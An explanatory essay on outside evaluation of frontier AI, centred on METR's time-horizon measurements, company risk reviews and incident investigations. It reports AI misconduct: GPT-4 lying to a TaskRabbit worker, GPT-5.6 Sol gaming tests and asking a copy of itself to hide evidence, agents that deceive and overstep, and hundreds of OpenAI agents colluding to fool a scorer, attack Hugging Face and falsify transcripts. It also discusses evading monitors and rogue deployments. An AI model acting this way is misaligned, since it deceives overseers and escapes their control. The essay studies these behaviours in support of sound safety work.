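# Third-party evaluators of frontier AI and whether they can be replaced

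## What is a third-party evaluator of frontier AI, and why have one?

A third-party evaluator of frontier AI is an organisation that assesses a highly capable AI system, or the company that developed it, and is neither that company nor one of its customers. Evaluators include nonprofits, businesses and government bodies. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR studies AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions, to find out whether their developers are "on track to lose control of them".

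A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as being no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of general tests. It uses ability rather than computing power or spending because ability bears more directly on risk. The newest models are also the ones that people, including their developers, have had the least time to understand.

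### What an evaluation measures

In an evaluation, researchers give a model questions or tasks and study what it does. Many academic benchmarks do this too. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explained the difference in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions that yields a score. Her team starts from a threat model, which is a story of how something very bad could happen, and works out what the AI would have to do for the story to come true. The team then looks for tasks that could stand in for those activities, since nobody can let a model deal with real criminals, and asks how much it could learn from the model's success or failure at them. Each step leaves something out, and much of the skill is in knowing what.

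Evaluators test two different things about a model. The first is capability, or what the model can do when testers push it to do its best. They do this through elicitation, which means using prompting, software tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. The British government's AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has a long way to go before it can claim to reach the ceiling that a determined user might reach. A model that completes a task can do it, but a failure shows only that one team, with its own tools and deadline, did not get the model to succeed. People also fail tasks for odd reasons. Barnes recalled that a research engineer from Anthropic, one of the leading developers, scored nothing on a METR task after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work.

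A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do, including actions nobody asked for, such as lying or straying outside its assignment. Heavy coaxing would spoil the measurement because the aim is to see ordinary behaviour. A model able to break into a server may never do so unasked, and a less capable one may try and fail. Findings about capability and propensity also call for different responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) explains that a developer might train a model that is good at hacking to refuse such requests from the public, but if a model misbehaves, the developer might disclose this or delay the release. METR began by evaluating capability and has more recently started to examine propensity and whether anyone would catch and contain an unwanted action.

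### Testing, reviewing, auditing, investigating

Testing models is the most familiar work that outside evaluators do. Much of it happens shortly before public release and is called pre-deployment evaluation. METR did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Developers often report outside evaluators' results in the system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests and safeguards.

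An evaluator can also review a developer's claims, which is more like refereeing a scientific paper than running an experiment. Some companies now write risk reports that argue how much danger their models pose, and an outsider judges whether the evidence supports their conclusions. METR published such a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

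An audit is more formal. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. This requires a standard worth meeting and access to much that the public does not see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, where they place the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Much of what people call AI auditing therefore still falls short of what an accountant would call an audit.

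The last kind of work is incident investigation. After something has gone wrong, the investigator tries to find out what the AI system did, why it did it, and whether it might do it again. In July 2026 METR published guidance on the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might need. METR had an occasion to conduct one almost immediately, after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

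These don't substitute well for one another. A model can do nothing alarming in a week of tests at a company that monitors its own agents poorly, and a company can fully follow a weak safety policy.

### What an outsider adds

The companies themselves see some use in outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that develop these models, lists three purposes for it: confirming safety claims, adding independence of method, and supplementing the developer's expertise.

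Independence of method matters because people who build something together tend to share assumptions about how it might fail. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, in which members of a close team keep doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. A separate team is more likely to try an attack that the first team never considered. It may also have worked with several developers, which would help it judge whether one company's safeguards look weak compared with another's.

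Specialist knowledge is the more concrete benefit. Judging whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon takes people who know the biology, and some of the relevant facts are secret. A private company can't get those facts just by hiring experts, but the AI Security Institute points out that state-backed evaluators can build national-security information into their tests.

Developers also have a conflict of interest when they judge the safety of their own models, because they lose money by delaying a release. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. An outsider with no stake in the launch has less to lose by reporting bad news, and readers have more reason to believe it when it reports good news. In practice, evaluators may not be fully independent, since they depend on companies for access, if not for money.

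As evidence that third-party evaluation improves safety, Brundage and colleagues cite pre-deployment tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found problems that developers fixed before release. These tests show that outsiders find real faults, but not that the developers would have missed them. Several of the paper's many contributors also work for evaluators, and its lead author works at an institute devoted to this kind of auditing. The Forum's members have the opposite interest because they are the ones being assessed, so their agreement on the basic benefits counts for more.

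### What an outsider cannot see

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies have the access needed to judge the risk but lack credibility, while outsiders who are free of conflicts of interest often lack that access.

Most third-party testers have reached the model through an API, which lets them send requests and receive the model's output. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this leaves out much of what now matters. Developers use their most capable models inside the company to write code and do research, often before anyone else has them. The danger then depends on what the agents have permission to access, whether monitoring software detects misbehavior, and whether a person reads the alert. Testers can't see any of this through an API. In the incidents of summer 2026, agents inside companies escaped the closed test environments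 meant to hold them. This has led to recent interest in embedded evaluators, who work within a company with access close to an employee's.

Other limits would remain even if evaluators worked inside the developer. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to be sure results mean much beyond the settings of the test. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave accordingly. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not doing so for some long-term goal beyond it. Evaluations can support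 conclusions like this one, which are useful but much narrower than "this model is safe".

### How the field began

Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start an evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that the researcher Paul Christiano had founded. The team, ARC Evals, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and concentrated on one threat, autonomous replication. It tested whether an AI could survive on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The staff ran a model in a loop that repeatedly prompted it for its next action. They carried out the safe actions and simulated the rest. For example, if the model emailed a target, a researcher received the message and replied as the target.

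GPT-4 was the first famous model that third-party evaluators tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them (train them further for the tasks). ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, which could process more text at once and solved problems better. ARC wanted to know whether the model, running on a cloud service with a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, and hiding its traces.

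One episode in ARC's testing became much better known than the result. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The exchange was a striking sign of things to come, but it was one step in one task, and ARC found overall that the versions it tested were ineffective at autonomous replication.

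OpenAI qualified even that conclusion, writing that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. It released GPT-4 to the public before that work was done. ARC Evals said in this period that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. The conclusion held up reasonably well. Barnes told Filan that her team had forecast how soon the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought it couldn't, and that the surprises came in at the low end of the forecast. She still would not rule out that some untried technique could get the model to do more.

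ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became an independent nonprofit called METR. Governments were setting up their own evaluators around the same time. Britain's institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, says its team dates from November 2023, and it soon agreed to joint testing with an American institute. An international network of such institutes followed a year later. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, and calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trust in advanced AI.

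Demand for third-party evaluators jumped after the incidents of summer 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed. At the end of September, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. The supply of evaluators is small by comparison. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

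### Counterfactual impact

Suppose a man drives his elderly neighbour to a hospital appointment. The lift is valuable, since without transport she would miss her treatment. But if her daughter was free that morning and would have taken her, the only difference he made was that the daughter kept her morning. If the only alternative was a bus that would have got the neighbour there an hour late, he made more of a difference, though still less than the whole value of the treatment.

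The counterfactual impact of a person or organisation is the difference between what happens with them and what would have happened without them. For an evaluator, it depends on both how valuable the work is and whether somebody else would have done it anyway. A test might catch a dangerous flaw that a government institute would have caught the same week, in which case the test was valuable but the evaluator's counterfactual impact was slight. Duller work might matter more because nobody else would have done it.

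If one evaluator disappeared, the most common result would probably be that another ran a similar test later, with less skill, or under a contract that kept the results private. An evaluator should be compared with that substitute, and the comparison can change even when the evaluator's own work does not. When ARC tested GPT-4, Britain's institute did not yet exist. Three and a half years later, a government, a rival nonprofit or a consulting firm might take on a similar job, though it is unclear how well they would do it.

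## How does METR measure what an AI agent can do?

ARC Evals had no scale for measuring how far GPT-4 fell short of autonomous replication, or how fast later models were closing the gap. Ordinary benchmarks don't provide one. A score of 60% on a set of coding questions means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions, and two years later every leading model may score close to 100%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, proposed measuring the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. AI agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and the time horizon is based on that pattern. The hours in a two-hour horizon therefore describe the difficulty of the task. Many people misread them as how long the agent works, but the agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

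### From tasks to a curve

The first version of the test had 170 tasks from three collections. One consists of 66 short steps from a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds each, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. HCAST supplies 97 software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench adds seven machine learning research problems, with eight hours allotted to each. In one nine-minute task, the agent must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In another that takes about an hour, it must write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it must speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. A computer can grade every task, which keeps the test affordable but limits the kind of work it can include.

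METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It gave them mostly the same instructions and tools as the agents and asked them to work as fast as they could. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks for which they had no usable timing.

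To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. The agent then attempts each task several times, because the same model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR's current procedure uses six, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task gives a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Software and staff search the records for runs in which the agent tricked the scorer, and several people review the suspicious ones. The process takes at least a week or two because equipment breaks and tasks need repair, though in theory it could be done in a day.

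METR now has a success rate for each task and a human time for each task. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a person. METR fits the other two numbers, h and β, by choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The number h is the agent's 50% horizon, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. METR also gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so that large families don't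 dominate the result.

An invented agent might have a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 per doubling of task length (so the logarithms are to base 2). A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the number inside the σ is −1.2 and the predicted success rate is about 23%. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, which gives +1.2 and about 77%. An 80% success rate requires about 1.39 inside the σ, which corresponds to a task 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, so this agent's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. With a steeper curve, the 80% horizon would be closer to 60 minutes.

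The success rate of one half is an average over tasks, and few individual tasks have a rate close to it. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

### The series to 2026

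The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (spring 2025). Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days over those six years, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR replaced the original suite in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table below shows how leading models have done on the new suite.

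| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 11 h 59 min | 5 h to 66 h |
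| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | at least 16 h | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first five rows are METR's January figures, from before its March correction. METR calculates the intervals by resampling, which means it repeatedly draws a random selection of task families, tasks and runs, recalculates the horizon each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The intervals show how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

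The new suite left the doubling time since 2019 almost unchanged, at 196 days, but shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89. Much of this came from changing the tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it has sped up since 2024.

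The correction of 3 March 2026 removed a penalty on large values of β from METR's fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches the 50% line at a longer task. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That is small compared with the intervals in the table, but most of the other reasonable ways METR tried to draw the curve also lowered the recent 50% figures, by as much as 35%.

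### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to half, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and by early 2026 it had too few. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and the best models were passing some of the hardest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite nearly saturated weeks after its release. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) quoted a warning from METR's David Rein, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and pointed to the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

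The method gives strange results near the ceiling. METR changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of twelve. The logistic curve assumes almost perfect success on trivial tasks, so when a real model fails a few, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve. With so few very long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and a few careless errors on easy tasks can therefore add hours to a model's horizon.

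METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite. The last row of the table therefore gives a lower bound. Longer tasks would raise this limit, but a 100-hour task is very expensive to build and even more expensive to time. METR has also been trying other measures, such as an "expenditure horizon" that The Decoder described in *METR introduces a new metric*.

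### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

Cheating further complicated METR's time-horizon measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which began in June 2026, before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had run on its standard scaffold. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the secret tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

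METR usually marks such runs as failures, which puts Sol's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the top of which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. When an agent steals an answer, we can't tell whether it could have found the answer honestly. Leaving those runs out removes all the data on several long tasks, which are the ones that matter most for a model this strong. The rate of cheating may also depend on how the instructions are worded. Sol's propensity to cheat therefore made its capability harder to measure.

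METR still had to assess the risk, and it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores. The judgement may well be right, but it depended partly on the developer, because OpenAI had supplied those scores.

METR also concluded from the cheating that OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies, because Sol's bad behaviour was fairly blatant and OpenAI's monitoring had picked up further incidents and passed them on. It would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks a test before release can't settle whether a model has learned to hide bad behaviour, since that takes deep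 access to the company's internal systems.

METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, in partnership with Anthropic, and published a summary on 22 September 2026. When it assessed the pace of progress inside Anthropic that autumn, it used a different measure, the company's own index of benchmark results. By that index, progress since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This kind of index doesn't need to convert scores into human hours, so it doesn't depend on timing people. METR warned that the index still covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

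### How good are the human timings?

The time-horizon graph is one of the most widely shared charts in AI. It has drawn a lot of criticism, and some of the best comes from METR's own staff.

METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that last eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of task lengths across the whole suite come from an expert's estimate because METR had no valid timing. By comparing estimates with timings for tasks that had both, METR concluded that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The most extreme values in data this noisy are usually exaggerated, so many of the tasks with the longest labels are probably shorter than labeled. When METR tried to correct for this, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by between 25% and 40%, though METR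 was very unsure of the size of the effect.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects to the choice of people METR timed, calling them an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers. They were a select group, since most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors accepted that other choices would have changed the results. The best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have finished faster, which would have shortened the measured task lengths and lowered every horizon. Counting failed attempts would have increased the task lengths, and the effect could be quite large, since only 286 of the 558 attempts on the collections of longer tasks succeeded. METR dropped the failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

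The author's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single figure. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even fairly large errors in the timings barely change the doubling time. If every horizon were ten times too long, models would reach any given length about two years later than the graph suggests, because a factor of ten is a little over three doublings at seven months each. That delay would matter, but the doubling time would stay the same.

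This works for an error that affects all tasks alike, but less well for one specific to the long tasks. In the note, the author accepts a colleague, Tom Cunningham's, point that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 if it has consistently over- or underestimated how long those tasks take, since most of them have no timings.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that the intervals are too wide to separate models whose abilities clearly differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This complaint is only partly fair, because METR gives all the models the same test. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all their scores together, so METR can compare two models more precisely than their separate intervals suggest. Even so, the METR author sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

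Nguyen and Fithian raise a subtler problem with the scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Their version predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's does. It implies that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth in the graph. If they are right, some of the doublings after GPT-4 required little progress, and each doubling since then has represented more.

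### Could the models have seen the answers?

About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks in the current suite, so models might have been trained on them. This seems to make little difference for most models, since leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks alone.

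Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on a task that Opus 4.5 had never completed. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so the scores are probably genuine. The bigger concern is that a handful of tasks could move the headline figure by 40%.

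A company could also raise its score without seeing the answers. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, points out that the leading models had horizons of one to four hours during 2025, when the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks are public, so a company that trained its model heavily on them could raise the model's horizon, possibly without meaning to, even if the solutions stayed private.

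### Is half the time good enough?

After METR published the Mythos result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Nobody would keep an accountant who got half the returns wrong, and Marcus regards unreliability as the central problem with this kind of AI. He also noted that the task suite is much further from exhaustion if METR requires 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours at 50% and about four hours at 80%.

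METR agrees that nobody should hand a model every task shorter than its horizon. Some work is only worth automating at success rates above 98%. METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest to measure. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each length range, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

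METR also replies that the trend is much the same at both levels. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. This is weaker support than it looks because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements, as the note acknowledges. The 80% figures may also be too low, since the same mistakes on easy tasks that raise the 50% horizon lower the 80% one. Some other reasonable curves would double the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6. So Marcus is right that the graph can't show whether AI agents are becoming dependable, which also means it can't show that they aren't.

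### Are the tasks like real work?

Real work rarely comes with complete instructions and a program that marks the result. Witkin bases much of his argument on this, drawing on the paper's own list of differences between METR's tasks and real work. The tasks involve no other people or agents to work with or against. Few require the agent to economise on a scarce resource, and in few does a mistake have severe consequences. The January note gives a reason to expect such a test to overstate the models' abilities. Developers train models on tasks that a computer can grade, so anything METR can score automatically resembles what the models have practised.

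To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of equal length, but they were improving at about the same rate on both. The team also gave agents a few real jobs from METR's own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take two hours for a capable freelancer who has never seen the project, while someone who knew it well might need between 7 and 24 minutes.

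METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to work other than software and found that time horizons vary widely. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where an agent had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR found exponential growth in other fields too, which supports the general picture of fast progress, but an agent's time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to the length of office tasks it can complete.

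The most serious challenge to METR's measurements is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026 by the writer Ramez Naam, which uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

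Some of that gap is expected, because company researchers know their own projects, whereas METR's contractors were unfamiliar with METR's. If the same factor of 5 to 18 applied here, it would leave the projections about two to eight times too long. Naam also derived the projections from a general capability index, and METR has no reliable measurement of models this strong to compare them with.

Naam's finding about growth is harder to explain away. He reports that between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's graph would predict. METR has argued that AI does worse on messy work but improves at it just as fast, based on models released up to early 2025. Naam's finding covers only four months at one company, and researchers may be giving their agents harder tasks as the agents improve. But if the slower growth continues,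 METR's graph will have been a poor guide to how soon AI can take over the work of the people who build it, even though it was right about software tests.

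## How does METR assess a company's risks and investigate incidents?

A time horizon describes one model's performance on one set of tasks, which only partly determines whether a company might lose control of its AI agents. In January 2025 METR argued that testing models before release is "not an adequate framework for AI risk management", because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it.

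Part of the problem is that a company can use a model internally before releasing it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 but had not released them by early November. An evaluator who waited for the release would have missed the period when staff were already using these models to build the next ones.

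METR now prefers to assess a company periodically, looking at the models the company is using at the time and the safeguards around them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), addressed to its donors, calls this approach "much more promising" for risks from misalignment, where an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. The release date still matters for misuse, since criminals can't easily misuse a model that only the company's staff can access.

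### The Frontier Risk Report

METR first tried this kind of risk assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report on all four companies, none of which had the right to approve it.

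METR mainly investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

To judge the agents' means, METR combined what the companies told it with results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did best on tasks where a computer can easily check progress. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which a lasting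 rogue deployment would need.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, companies' private reports and its own tests. It rated each by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. "Motive" is therefore a strong word for these habits, though an agent that has them might start a rogue deployment just to finish a task.

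The agents' opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language for hard tasks, so a company that read their reasoning had a good chance of catching a plan. Besides observing the models' behaviour, METR also received details of their design from the companies, which ruled out long chains of reasoning that never appeared as text. Monitoring systems already in use had caught many harmful actions, though they varied in quality. Outside staff have since spent weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, as one METR researcher had earlier done at Anthropic, and both tests found weaknesses.

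METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It thought the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. These limits are reassuring only if the company is looking for rogue deployments and is willing to prioritize shutting them down.

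METR also pooled its findings and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers of the public report can't tell whose monitoring was poor, or whether one of the four companies was much worse than the others. The conclusion also applied only to a short period, because METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

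### Six days at OpenAI

In July, agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies, overstepped their limits on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular vulnerability to break into software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face.

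METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at its premises for a total of six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The original plan was two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clear up how it had put the data together and then to fill gaps they had pointed out. They saw more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and raw reasoning. They spent roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI on running models for their analysis.

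OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. Many of those that started looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, because the benchmark's creators had included some vulnerabilities that don't let an attacker in. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

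The agents then organised research into fooling the scorer. While active, one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that took them on often delegated parts to others. Some agents joined experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get around a check that, as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented.

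This fits METR's earlier finding about motive, since the agents were cheating to complete tasks and apparently not to gain lasting power. It fits less well with the finding about means, because hundreds of agents cooperated for days and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The March conclusion may still have been right for the models METR assessed, since the July agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, but it was badly out of date by July.

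The investigation had serious limits. The data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity, and there was so much data that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also researched how to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false record of what an agent had done, although all the cases it saw were small. Until their third visit, the investigators mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name that appeared all over the message board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. If OpenAI had stuck to the original two days, that mistake might have gone into the published account.

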